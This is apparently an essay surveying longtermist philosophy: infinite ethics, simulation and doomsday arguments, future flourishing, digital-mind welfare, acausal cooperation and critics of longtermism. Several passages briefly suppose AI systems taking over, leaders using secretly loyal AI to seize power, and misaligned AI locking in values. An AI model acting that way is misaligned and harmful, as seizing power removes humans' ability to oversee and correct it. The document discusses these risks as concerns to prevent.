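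The conflict remains even if everyone gains. Imagine an endless street with houses numbered …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, where each house has one resident whose welfare equals the house number. If everyone gains one unit, there is still exactly one person at each level, so anonymity implies that the street is no better, even though every resident is better off.

Now suppose that everyone gains one unit and also moves two houses up. The new resident of house 10 came from house 8 and has a welfare of 9. Every person is better off, but every house has an occupant who is worse off than the previous one. Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must therefore decide whether it applies to people or to places. This choice never arises in a finite world, because adding up welfare by person or by place gives the same total.

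### Leaving out what the donor can't affect

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, look for a way to keep the spirit of the total view while still being able to rank acts in an infinite world. They start from a principle they call Sum of Differences, which nearly every proposal in the field implies. It compares two worlds by taking the difference in welfare at each location, which may be a person or a point in space and time, and adding up the differences. For example, one act might give Ben and Cat a welfare of 1 each and Ann nothing, while another gives Ann 1 and the other two nothing, and infinitely many other people have 1 either way. Subtracting the second outcome from the first gives −1 for Ann, 1 each for Ben and Cat, and 0 for everyone else. The sum is 1, so helping Ben and Cat is better.

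A similar principle covers risk. For each location, the donor multiplies each possible level of welfare by the change in its probability, then adds up the results. Locations where her choice changes no probabilities contribute nothing, so she can ignore them and sum the rest as usual. If she can predictably affect only finitely many people, the longtermist calculation is unchanged.

Physics gives her some reason to think this is her situation. Her influence can't travel faster than light, and life as we know it should end when the universe runs out of usable energy. On some cosmological models, random fluctuations would keep producing conscious brains forever after that, and her choices might alter which ones appear. But she has no idea how, so her probability that any particular brain will appear is the same whether or not she buys bednets.

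Future engineers might create new universes, or build a computer that performs infinitely many operations and so simulates infinitely many minds. If the donor helps humanity survive, she slightly raises the chance of this too. When an action's only effect is to make infinitely many good lives more probable, Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle still gives a clear answer, which strongly favours longtermism because almost all such effects lie in the far future. The principle also gives infinite possibilities absolute priority over finite ones, which is the fanaticism that many longtermists hoped to avoid.

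Sum of Differences gives no answer when infinitely many people gain and infinitely many others lose. Suppose an infinite future society could have equal institutions, under which people's welfare levels alternate between 3 and 4, or unequal ones, under which they alternate between 2 and 6. Changing from the equal institutions to the unequal ones takes 1 from half the people and gives 2 to the other half. Adding these changes in the order −1 + 2 − 1 + 2 and so on gives a total that grows without limit. But taking three losses for every gain, −1 − 1 − 1 + 2 and so on, gives a total that falls without limit, and both orders eventually include everyone. The principle applies only when the order makes no difference, so it can't rank the two societies.

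A theory could rank more cases by taking into account where people live, but then location would matter morally. Some gaps may be unavoidable. If a theory satisfies even a weak Pareto principle, and swapping the welfare of finitely many people makes a world no better or worse, the theory must either leave some infinite worlds unranked or rank them by a rule that nobody could write down. Tarsney and Wilkinson hope that the right theory will leave few real choices unranked, but they concede that nobody has found it.

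#### What correlated choices add

Under EDT, the donor faces these difficulties whenever she gives to charity, because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many people in situations just like hers, and her choice is evidence about what they all do. If she reasons causally, she faces them only in connection with exotic technologies. *On infinite ethics* likewise distinguishes causal from acausal ways of influencing infinitely many places, and notes that the causal ways require stranger science.

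Correlated choice makes some decisions very easy. If an act helps somebody and harms nobody, every difference is positive, and the act is infinitely better than doing nothing. But most choices between charities involve different beneficiaries. Suppose one charity would save a child and another would save ten other people. If infinitely many copies of the donor switch to the second charity, ten other people live for each child who dies, but both totals are infinite. If we add one gain of 10 for every eleven losses of 1, the sum falls forever, but if we add them one for one, it rises forever. Sum of Differences therefore can't rank saving ten people above saving one, even though that is a very easy moral question.

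The expanding-regions method from "The Evidentialist's Wager" does favour saving ten, as long as the copies are spread fairly evenly through space, so it still makes people's location matter. Rejecting EDT may not avoid the problem either. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that if the donor treats uncertainty about decision theory like any other uncertainty, even a small credence in EDT changes the prospects of infinitely many people.

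### Impartiality when nobody knows how long the future lasts

In *Problems for Impartiality*, Russell (2022) sets those technical difficulties aside and argues that impartiality has ethical problems of its own. He imagines two planets threatened by a substance that will eventually decay and cause widespread suffering. If people leave it alone, there is a 1/3 chance that the first generation on both planets suffers, a 2/9 chance that the next two generations on both do, a 4/27 chance that the next four do, and so on. If they bury it, one planet chosen at random escapes, but on the other the suffering starts later and lasts twice as long.

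| Generation | Risk of suffering if left alone | Risk of suffering if buried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2–3 | 22% | 17% |
| 4–7 | 15% | 11% |
| 8–15 | 10% | 7% |

Burying the substance lowers the risk for every generation on both planets, so it is the better option by a principle Russell calls "Better for Everyone". But it never reduces the number of victims. If one generation would have suffered on both planets, two generations suffer on one planet instead, and if two would have suffered on both, four suffer on one. If a victim counts the same wherever and whenever she lives, burying the substance improves no outcome, so it is no better overall by Russell's "Surely as Good" principle. An impartial person has to give up one of these two principles.

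Only finitely many people suffer in each outcome, but the expected number of victims is infinite because there is no limit on how long the suffering might last. The paradox can therefore arise even if the universe isn't already infinite. An impartial longtermist who thinks the future might be of any length has to deal with it too.

Russell's next problem threatens the strategy of ignoring whatever the donor can't affect. Suppose two planets each have their own supply of the substance, and the people on each decide separately what to do with it. For either planet alone, burying the substance lowers the probability of every bad outcome, so the people on each seem to have a good reason to bury it. But if both groups do, the result is sure to be no better than if neither had. One way to avoid this problem is to deny that people can ignore populations they can't affect when making moral decisions.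 The donor might then need to know how life is going in unreachable galaxies before choosing a charity.

Russell also argues that impartial people can hardly avoid preferring any chance of an infinite good to any finite good, as Beckstead and Thomas found for reckless people. Bednets would then matter for their effect on the chances of eternal life or endless new universes, and Russell can't imagine how anyone would estimate that.

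Someone who discounts future welfare can avoid these problems, since later suffering counts for less and burying does improve the outcome. But she has to give up impartiality between times. Russell isn't confident that impartiality is false, but he thinks philosophers underrate the case against it. Discounting over time also doesn't help if infinitely many people are alive now in distant parts of space. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider discounting and three other ways to avoid the problems: partiality towards particular people, a narrow person-affecting view, and ignoring tiny probabilities. All four weaken the case for longtermism, and Tarsney and Wilkinson find each less plausible than living with the puzzles of infinity.

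### If most people like us are simulated

Civilizations with enough computing power could simulate the history of planets like ours, with conscious inhabitants who believe their world is the original. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if so, at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none choose to run many, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in one. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Teruji Thomas points out that the argument for thinking we are simulated is only as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people. According to Harris in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom has put the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20%.

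Longtermists who expect a future full of digital minds already accept much of what the simulation argument assumes. Brian Tomasik uses that argument against them in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). Short simulations need less computing than long ones, so most simulated Earths probably end within decades or centuries. In those worlds, work on the far future achieves nothing, while helping people or animals now does as much good as it would in any other world.

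Suppose there is one long-lived world and 10,000 short simulations of it, and a donor can't tell which she is in. A long-term act is worth 1,000 in the long-lived world and nothing in the simulations. A short-term act is worth 1 in every world. If all her copies choose as she does and she counts what they all achieve, the long-term act is worth 1,000 in total and the short-term act 10,001.

She can also compare the two acts without acausal reasoning. She is one person in one world, and the chance that it is the long-lived one is 1 in 10,001. The long-term act is then worth 1,000 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.1, and the short-term act is worth 1. Both figures are 10,001 times smaller than before, so the short-term act is still better by the same ratio. Tomasik finds the same agreement between the two methods in his more general model.

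The two methods agree because the example takes the number of simulations as given. If the donor instead thinks there is a 1% chance that no simulations exist, she needs a rule for reasoning from her own existence, and philosophers disagree about which rule is right. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), she reasons as if she were a random member of the relevant group of observers in whichever universe is real. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), she also gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers could be her.

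| Method, with a 1% chance of no simulations | Long-term act | Short-term act |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all correlated copies | 1,000 | 9,901 |
| One person, SSA | 10.1 | 1 |
| One person, SIA | 0.1 | 1 |

Under SSA, her chance of being in the long-lived world is now slightly above 1%, and the long-term act ranks higher. This reflects a common defence of longtermism, that she might not be simulated and, if she isn't, the stakes are enormous. Tomasik replies that her short-term acts also have enormous stakes once she counts all her copies. This reply requires correlated choice unless she accepts SIA, under which ordinary causal reasoning also favours the short-term act. So the simulation argument can favour the short term without acausal influence, but acausal influence can determine which act ranks higher for someone who uses SSA and is unsure whether simulations exist.

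#### Why a bigger future doesn't settle it

The figures of 1,000 and 10,000 are only illustrations. In Tomasik's model, *N* is the amount of conscious life in a civilization's far future, *E* is the amount on Earth in the near term, and *F* is the fraction of N that consists of detailed simulations of planets about to settle space. Each civilization then runs FN/E simulated planets. A short-term act is worth E on each of them and on the real one, for a total of E + FN. A long-term act matters only on the real planet, where it is worth N × T × D. *T* adjusts for future experiences being more intense or easier to influence, and *D* for the difficulty of steering the far future. The ratio of long-term to short-term value is

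NTD ÷ (E + FN) = TD ÷ (E/N + F).

If F is zero, the ratio grows with the size of the future, as longtermists usually assume. If F is much larger than E/N, the ratio is close to TD/F however large the future is, because a bigger future also contains more simulations.

Tomasik guesses that T is 10^4, D is 10^−3 and F is 10^−6, which makes long-term work ten million times as valuable as short-term work. He therefore doesn't conclude that the donor should switch to the short term. His argument removes much larger ratios, such as 10^30, but leaves three quantities that nobody can estimate well. F might be close to 1 or below 10^−15. If F were 10^−15 and his other guesses were right, long-term work would be 10^16 times as valuable.

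A longtermist can reply that some simulations might run for a very long time. In the example with 10,000 simulations, if only ten had futures as valuable as the real one, the long-term act would be worth 11,000, more than the short-term act's 10,001. Tomasik answers that long simulations take a lot of computing power. A civilization can't simulate more conscious life than its computers can support, so the futures in all its simulations combined contain at most as much conscious life as its own future. That would raise the value of the long-term act from 1,000 to at most 2,000, still far below 10,001. This limit applies to what civilizations simulate on average, and it fails if the simulators' universe has unlimited computing power. Even then, he expects long simulations to contain civilizations that run short simulations of their own.

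The donor also has reason to doubt the value assigned to bednets. The economist Robin Hanson describes a simulation built for one guest at a party, in which the rest of the city doesn't exist until the guest goes outside. In a simulation like that, the children who need bednets may never exist. If only 500 of the 10,000 simulations contain them, buying bednets is worth 501 and the long-term act is worth more. Tomasik thinks such partial simulations might justify slightly more concern for people one can see.

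The argument also depends on counting the same good deed in 10,000 simulations 10,000 times, so it is much weaker under Unification, the view that identical experiences count once. If simulated people aren't conscious, short-term acts do no extra good, but much of the digital future that longtermists hope for also has no value.

### The odds of being this early

About 10^11 people have been born so far. If 10^45 people will eventually live, only one in 10^34 of them is born as early as the donor. According to the *doomsday argument*, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, being born this early is evidence that far fewer than 10^45 people will ever live.

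Suppose the donor initially gives equal odds to a short future, with 2 × 10^11 people in total, and a long one, with 10^45. Under SSA, with all humans as the group, her chance of being among the first 10^11 people is one in two if the future is short and one in 10^34 if it is long. Since she is among them, her probability for the long future falls from 50% to 2 in 10^34. Multiplying that by 10^45 people gives 2 × 10^11 expected lives, twice the number still to come in the short future. A longer future would not raise this number, because its probability would fall as fast as its population grew.

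| Rule | Probability of the long future | Expected future lives |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, all humans | 2 in 10^34 | 3 × 10^11 |
| SSA, only people living before space settlement | 50% | 5 × 10^44 |
| SIA | 50% | 5 × 10^44 |

With 3 × 10^11 future lives at stake, the donor's $100 saves about 0.00006 lives if spent on pandemic preparedness, far fewer than if spent on bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the same $100 spent on AI safety still saves 0.3 lives, twelve times as many as bednets. The doomsday argument therefore removes the astronomical numbers but doesn't make near-term charity clearly better.

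As the second row shows, the result under SSA depends on the group. If the donor compares herself only with people who live before space settlement, and both futures contain equally many of them, she learns nothing from her position about which future is coming. Tomasik uses a group much like this one. But there is no agreed way to choose the group, and the choice changes the expected population by a factor of more than 10^33. Digital minds make the choice even harder. If they belong in the group, the donor should be surprised to find herself biological and should lower her estimate of how many digital minds will ever exist. If they aren't conscious, they aren't observers, and the fact that she is biological needs no explanation.

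Under SIA, the long future starts with a large advantage because it contains so many more people she might have been. Her early position then counts against it by the same factor, which brings her back to 50%. The drawback is a strong bias towards populous universes. Bostrom imagines a philosopher who hears that physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Using SIA, the philosopher says the test is hardly worth running, since the odds are already a trillion to one in favour of the theory with more observers.

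The researcher Katja Grace has argued that SIA can also count against a large human future in another way. We see no sign that other civilizations have spread through the galaxy, so some step between lifeless matter and interstellar settlement must be very hard. Suppose it is equally likely that only one civilization reaches our stage and is certain to settle the galaxy, or that a million reach it and each has a one in a million chance of doing so. Under SIA, the second possibility is a million times as likely as the first, because it contains a million times as many people in our position. Humanity's chance of settling the galaxy then falls from about 50% to two in a million. If settlement would lead to 10^45 people, the expected number is still 2 × 10^39.

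Updateless agents don't have to choose between SSA and SIA, because they keep the probabilities they had before considering their own position. People among the first 10^11 exist in both the short future and the long one, so the long future keeps its 50% probability and its full stakes. As in the simulation example, this gives the same ranking as SIA with ordinary causal reasoning.

Simulations could also explain why the donor seems to live so early. If a millionth of the 10^45 people live in simulations of our period, then the chance of seeming to be early in a long future is one in a million instead of one in 10^34. Under SSA with all these people in the group, her probability for the long future rises to about two in a million. But nearly everyone who seems early in that future is simulated, and only one in 10^28 of them can really affect the rest. Multiplying her probability of a long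 future by her chance of being one of those people, and then by 10^45, gives 2 × 10^11 lives, the same as without the simulations, so the higher probability of a long future doesn't increase her expected influence over it.

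## What the arguments would have people do now

Longtermists and writers on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) recommend several broad uses for the donor's $100, and these rest on different premises. The moral premises are equal weight for equal interests (M1), a vast and perhaps largely digital future population (M2), the claim that additional good lives and better lives both improve the world (M3), present acts with lasting effects (M4), and ranking acts by expected value (M5). The acausal premises (A1 to A5) concern unreachable agents whose choices resemble the donor's closely enough that her choice is evidence about theirs.

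| Priority | Premises behind it | Needs acausal premises? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing extinction risk | M1 to M5, including the claim that additional good lives improve the world | No |
| Improving futures in which humanity survives | M1, M2, M4, M5, and the claim that better lives improve the world | No |
| Protecting digital minds | M1 applied to physical makeup, and some chance that digital minds are moral patients; M2 and M4 for effects on the far future | No |
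| Preventing vast suffering | M1, M2, M4, M5, and the claim that less suffering improves the world | No |
| Cooperating with people and civilizations within reach | Ordinary gains from trade, or concern for the others' interests | No |
| Serving the values of agents beyond reach | A1 to A5 | Yes, unless the donor already shares those values |

### Survival and the quality of what follows

Much longtermist work aims to prevent human extinction or an AI takeover. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves similar priority. He measures "Surviving" by the probability of avoiding a near-term catastrophe that would leave the future worth roughly nothing. "Flourishing" is the value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

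His illustration puts Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which is close to his own view. The future is then worth 8% of the best one in expectation. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. The gain from perfect Flourishing is therefore 36 times as large. If S is Surviving and F is Flourishing, the ratio is

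S(1 − F) ÷ [(1 − S)F].

With S at 99% and F at 1%, it is 9,801.

The result depends heavily on the low figure for Flourishing. Someone who thinks a rich, free and peaceful civilization would already achieve 80% of what is possible gets a ratio of 1. MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse defend the low figure in later essays, arguing that the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to home in on.

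The ratio also compares the value of solving each problem completely, which nobody can pay to do. If $1 billion removed a thousandth of the risk of catastrophe, the same money would do as much good by closing 1/36,000 of the gap in Flourishing. But nobody knows whether it could close even that much. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

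Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the practical essay in the series, suggests preventing leaders from using secretly loyal AI systems to seize power, delaying large-scale claims on space, and improving how groups vote. Forethought expects many of its ideas to prove misguided or even harmful, so the donor may be as clueless about their long-run effects as she is about those of AI safety research. M4 is also harder to defend for these proposals than for preventing extinction, because extinction is permanent, while a good law about space lasts only if no later government repeals it.

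#### Futures worse than nothing

The forum essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that MacAskill and Moorhouse model the value of the future as a product of factors between zero and one, which leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. For example, humanity might spread suffering wild animals across the universe or give digital beings no moral consideration.

How much surviving futures vary in value matters even if their average stays the same. Suppose half of them are worth 40% of the best possible future and the other half are worth −20%. The average is still 10%, so preventing extinction gains 10% on average. Turning a bad future into an empty one gains 20%, and turning it into a good one gains 60%. A donor who can identify the causes of bad futures may therefore do more good by working on them than by raising the odds of survival.

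MacAskill counts *s-risks*, the risks of astronomical suffering, as failures of Flourishing. He accepts that they may be the top priority for people with some values, though his series is mostly about making good futures better. A donor can want to prevent vast suffering whether or not happy people are worth creating, but she still needs M4, because her work has to affect what happens long after her death.

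### Whether work for digital minds can wait

Protecting digital minds could matter now if some existing or near-future systems can suffer, and a donor can accept this reason without any premise about the far future. The longtermist reason is that early decisions might settle how people treat digital minds for a very long time. Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, and thinks governments may soon decide some questions about their legal status. Companies already have legal personality, and there may be economic reasons to give AI agents something similar. People who profit from owning digital minds may also become unwilling to give them up.

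Nobody has a settled proposal for what those rights should be. Human owners might exploit digital minds, but giving those minds equal votes would produce the digital majority that Shulman and Bostrom describe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, MacAskill said he has no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. Forethought thinks giving AI systems too many rights too early could make them harder to control, but that treating them well and paying them for their work could reduce their incentive to take over.

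These difficulties are a reason to leave the subject to a wiser civilization. The forum essay *Is AI welfare work puntable?* describes the case for waiting. Progress on AI welfare is hard today, more capable AI could help with it later, and humanity doesn't need the answer to avoid an AI takeover or permanent authoritarian rule. A secure civilization might eventually hold a *long reflection*, a period for working out what matters before doing anything irreversible. If it does, and then acts on its conclusions, work done now will have made little difference.

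The essay nevertheless concludes that waiting is probably a mistake. An AI or a small group of people might take power and lock in their values before any such reflection. If training had shaped the AI's values imperfectly, what it had absorbed about digital welfare by then could matter enormously. Power might instead stay divided, and some groups might send out missions to settle space without thinking about the digital minds on board. The essay recommends postponing most of the difficult technical and philosophical work and concentrating on strategy, policy and building coalitions. Some research would still be useful now because interesting findings attract people to the field and help them judge which policies to support.

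Suppose the donor is 70% confident that a careful reflection will happen and will reach the right answer whatever anyone does now. Work on digital welfare can then affect the far future only in the other 30% of cases, which reduces its value but doesn't eliminate it. It also competes with work that makes the reflection more likely, which would help with every other postponed question too. In *Aligned AI concentrates power in a small group of humans*, a forum reply on the same dispute, the author doubts that the people in charge would choose a long reflection without a good deal of persuasion. The author would put many more resources into making one happen, but supports extra spending on AI welfare only slightly.

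Temporary rules are a possible compromise. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, especially where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with AI rights and the use of space. Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later.

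Forethought suggests that the term of such rules could be measured in subjective time or in the amount of computing done since they took effect. For a digital mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, 20 calendar years would be 20,000 subjective years of waiting. A short term doesn't guarantee a fair review, though, because the people who renew the law may own the minds.

### What ECL would change

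Finnveden has made the most detailed attempt to work out what ECL implies in practice. He would leave most of the cooperation to later civilizations, so he looks for choices that people have to make now. The largest effect he estimates concerns how AI systems that depart from their makers' intentions would treat alien civilizations, including any they meet. People might be able to make such systems less spiteful, more willing to compromise, or less likely to make rash commitments early on.

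#### The estimate of 1.5 to 10

Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, compares helping one's own values with helping those of a randomly chosen civilization. Let *f* be how much the donor already cares about benefits to a random civilization's values, as a share of how much she cares about benefits to her own. Let *r*, as before, be how strong her choice is as evidence about agents with different values, relative to agents who share hers. ECL raises the weight she should give the random civilization from f to

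f + r(1 − f),

which multiplies it by 1 + r(1 − f)/f.

Finnveden thinks there is a one-in-three chance that his values will turn out to be fairly simple, such as a form of hedonism, and that a third of evolved civilizations that care about the whole universe would then share them. If his values turn out to be complex, he expects to care about benefits to those civilizations a tenth as much as about benefits to his own. Averaging these possibilities puts f at about 18%. He guesses that r is one third, though he says he feels fairly clueless about it. With these inputs, the weight rises from 18% to about 45%, a multiplier of 2.5. He calls his inputs "terrible" and suspects that more thought would lead him to a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

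The table varies both inputs.

| Existing concern for a random civilization's values (f) | Multiplier if r = 1/3 | Multiplier if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 18% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| 2% | 17 | 5.9 |

ECL makes the most difference to people who otherwise care little about what aliens value. If the donor gives aliens' interests equal weight, as M1 requires, and serving a civilization's values usually makes its members better off, then her f is already close to 1 and ECL adds almost nothing. Someone with very unusual values has a large multiplier only if r stays reasonably high, which DiGiovanni and Buhler doubt.

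Finnveden's calculation assumes that other civilizations face similar choices with similar stakes. It leaves out civilizations run by misaligned AI, though he thinks including them would at most double the value of helping distant civilizations. He also doesn't estimate how valuable this work was to begin with, and multiplying its value by 2.5 makes no difference if nobody can predictably change how a misaligned AI would treat aliens.

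#### Slightly less weight on extinction

If a pandemic killed everyone, aliens might eventually settle some of the space that humanity would have used. ECL gives the donor a reason to count this as partly offsetting the loss. Finnveden limits the argument to extinction from causes other than AI, because an AI that destroyed humanity might settle the space itself.

He estimates that if no intelligent species from Earth settled space, about a third of the region humanity could have reached first would stay empty. He also puts the chance that intelligence would evolve again on Earth at perhaps two in three, which reduces the expected empty share to about a tenth. If the donor cared as much about the values of whoever settled the rest as about her own, preventing extinction would keep only a tenth of its value to her. If she gave their values half the weight of her own, the most that Finnveden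 expects ECL to justify for random aliens' values, it would keep 55% (1 − 0.5 × 0.9).

His other estimates give a smaller change. If the donor already gives the newcomers' values a weight of 18%, preventing extinction has 84% of its full value to her before she considers ECL. If ECL raises the weight to 45%, the figure falls to about 59%, a relative reduction of 30%. This is minor compared with the uncertainty in her other figures. An impartial donor who expects aliens to live good lives should make a similar adjustment without any acausal premise, because alien happiness counts as much as human happiness.

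ECL might also make an AI takeover look slightly less bad, if many distant cooperating AIs shared the AI's values. Finnveden considers this more speculative, since people's choices are probably weaker evidence about what AIs will do than about what evolved aliens will do. AI takeover is the main alternative priority for longtermists who work on extinction, so the two adjustments would partly cancel out.

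#### Helping people with other priorities

Finnveden thinks ECL's most important lesson about other humans is for longtermists who want very good futures and those who want to prevent very bad ones. They should do each other favours that take little effort, and avoid projects that help their own side but considerably set back the other. They should also choose work less by their values and more by what they are comparatively good at. A researcher who hopes for a very good future but is unusually good at preventing conflict between AI systems might work on that, expecting some distant researcher who cares mainly about suffering to make the corresponding choice.

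Two groups on Earth can also make a deal of this kind openly, and each can check whether the other keeps it. Acausal premises are necessary only when no such deal is available, or when the favour is larger than any expected return on Earth.

The same reasoning favours working to reduce a risk that both sides fear rather than competing over whose values will control the future. Finnveden accepts this argument but doubts that it affects many present decisions, because he doesn't see the competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, as mainly a contest between such moral views.

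*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* also treats building AI that cooperates with other value systems as ECL's main practical implication, whether or not the AI shares its makers' goals. This could benefit many distant agents without anyone having to identify them or their exact values. Finnveden adds that an AI which accepted ECL might leave humanity a solar system to live in instead of killing everyone, but only if enough distant agents specifically wanted civilizations like ours to survive, rather than the AI using those resources for something else.

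#### Whether anyone should act on it yet

Waiting looks more reasonable for acausal questions than for digital welfare, because later civilizations should be much better placed to cooperate. But Finnveden sees ways that people or AI systems could make irreversible mistakes before then. They might rush into binding commitments for fear that others will commit first. They might also learn too much about distant choices too early and lose their reason to cooperate, like the players who heard the postal worker's forecast. Finnveden suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and their makers are more competent.

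Few people seem to treat acausal arguments as a reason to change their main priorities. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk, which hosted some of the original research, doesn't currently prioritize ECL. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that acausal considerations are not particularly dominant on most views about AI safety, though they may push people slightly further towards widely shared values such as nonviolence. Forethought is somewhat more favourable and tentatively suggests encouraging ECL to get people to fund shared goods.

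### The charge that the future crowds out the present

The philosopher Alice Crary objects to longtermists' priorities on political as well as philosophical grounds. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she argues that they let the number of possible future people, including digital descendants, outweigh the suffering of people alive now. On their view, a disaster that killed billions would seem relatively unimportant if the survivors could rebuild. She credits Émile Torres, another prominent critic, with stressing that this reasoning could justify almost any means of preventing extinction, even one that killed millions.

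Crary's main example is climate change. She objects that MacAskill and Ord ask whether warming could cause extinction while huge numbers of people are already dying or losing their homes, many of them in groups that have long suffered injustice. Ord thinks environmental damage is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, by making politics unstable, than directly, but Crary doesn't see why that should make it less urgent than AI.

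Crary is equally critical of who pays for longtermist work and who benefits from it. Large private foundations decide what counts as a public good with little accountability to voters, and tax exemptions reduce the money voters could otherwise control. She thinks longtermists attract rich donors because they don't question the economic system that made those donors rich and let them see themselves as saviours. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major funder, went bankrupt in 2022 after its charitable fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organization. Crary considers the fraud allegations secondary, since she would object to the same arrangement even if every donor obeyed the law. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* similarly attributes the movement's prominence to "billionaire politics" and not to the strength of its arguments.

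Longtermists have several replies. MacAskill denies that people must maximize good outcomes by any means or whatever the personal sacrifice, and he accepts special obligations to people alive now. Greaves and MacAskill limit their claim about duty to acts that break no serious moral rule. Greaves and Tarsney estimate that the main longtermist programmes would take less than 2% of world output, which would leave plenty for poverty and climate change. But the donor can give her $100 to only one charity, and longtermists do recommend that she spend it on something other than bednets, so the children who would have slept under them still lose out.

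MacAskill's emphasis on Flourishing answers part of the complaint about disasters that leave survivors. Forethought argues that a war or pandemic that killed billions could destroy democracies and make the survivors less cooperative and less open-minded, with effects that might last indefinitely. It therefore doubts that longtermists should always put preventing extinction first. In the same essay, Forethought opposes letting the first company or country to reach space resources keep them, and favours stronger checks on anyone who could use AI to seize power. These proposals would restrain some of the richest people in the world, but they don't address Crary's complaint that rich donors choose which proposals to fund.

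Crary's deeper disagreement is with impartiality itself. She thinks that adding up welfare from an abstract, universal standpoint hides injustices that people can understand only through the history behind them. She also rejects Peter Singer's suggestion that the best way to help the future is to reduce poverty now, because he reasons from the same standpoint. Some effective altruists reply that they can evaluate social movements, not only medicines, and can use qualitative evidence from the social sciences. Crary doubts that they can do this while relying on the same abstract method.

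One of her examples shows why equal weight may not reassure critics. In his 2013 thesis, Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country could matter substantially more for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries tend to be more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that it is generally best for public health to prioritize worse-off countries. The original argument is compatible with M1, since it gives everyone's interests equal weight and then favours some people for their effects on others. A longtermist can dispute its factual claims or add a principle of fairness, but impartiality alone doesn't rule it out.

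### Whether liberal institutions would do better

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib share many longtermist hopes, including a civilization spread across much of the reachable universe, but they argue in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) that markets and democracy are the best way to get there. They compare longtermists to Karl Marx, who identified real dangers in industrial capitalism but failed to foresee how liberal societies would respond with higher wages and welfare states. They grant that many of MacAskill's concrete proposals, such as guarding against coups, are liberal, and instead criticize more general ideals that could become illiberal in practice.

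They are less worried than Forethought about a few owners claiming space first, because owners can trade and governments can break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. They also argue that values can be locked in only if one institution gains uncontested military and economic power, which elections and the separation of powers help prevent.

Markets work less well for beings who have nothing to trade. A digital mind that is someone's property can't buy its freedom or vote for better treatment. Goldstein and Salib would give legal rights to AI systems that have their own goals, but would limit these systems' share of votes or their reproduction so that nobody could win elections by copying supporters. Liberal institutions could therefore protect these minds, but only after people had decided which systems deserve these rights.

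Goldstein and Salib question the ideal of *viatopia*, MacAskill's name for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what that future is. MacAskill defines it more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. In Goldstein and Salib's example, a small group with good morals has a 20% chance of seizing power and reaching this threshold, while a liberal society would be certain to achieve 45% of the best outcome's value. The coup has an expected value of only 10% of the best outcome's, but only the coup could lead to viatopia. Under M5, the liberal society is clearly better, so the example is a stronger objection to aiming at a threshold than to maximizing expected value.

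Goldstein and Salib also criticize the long reflection. An economy growing 3% a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted two centuries to think before any radical change would have to block even modest growth. If the reflection is just the public debate that liberal societies already have, it is unclear what its supporters want to add. And if a superintelligent AI did the reflecting in an hour, people would have to choose between imposing its conclusions and letting it argue for them like anyone else. They suspect that the AI might fail to persuade many people. A donor who leaves the welfare of digital minds to a long reflection is therefore relying on a process that a free society might refuse to begin, or whose conclusions it might reject.
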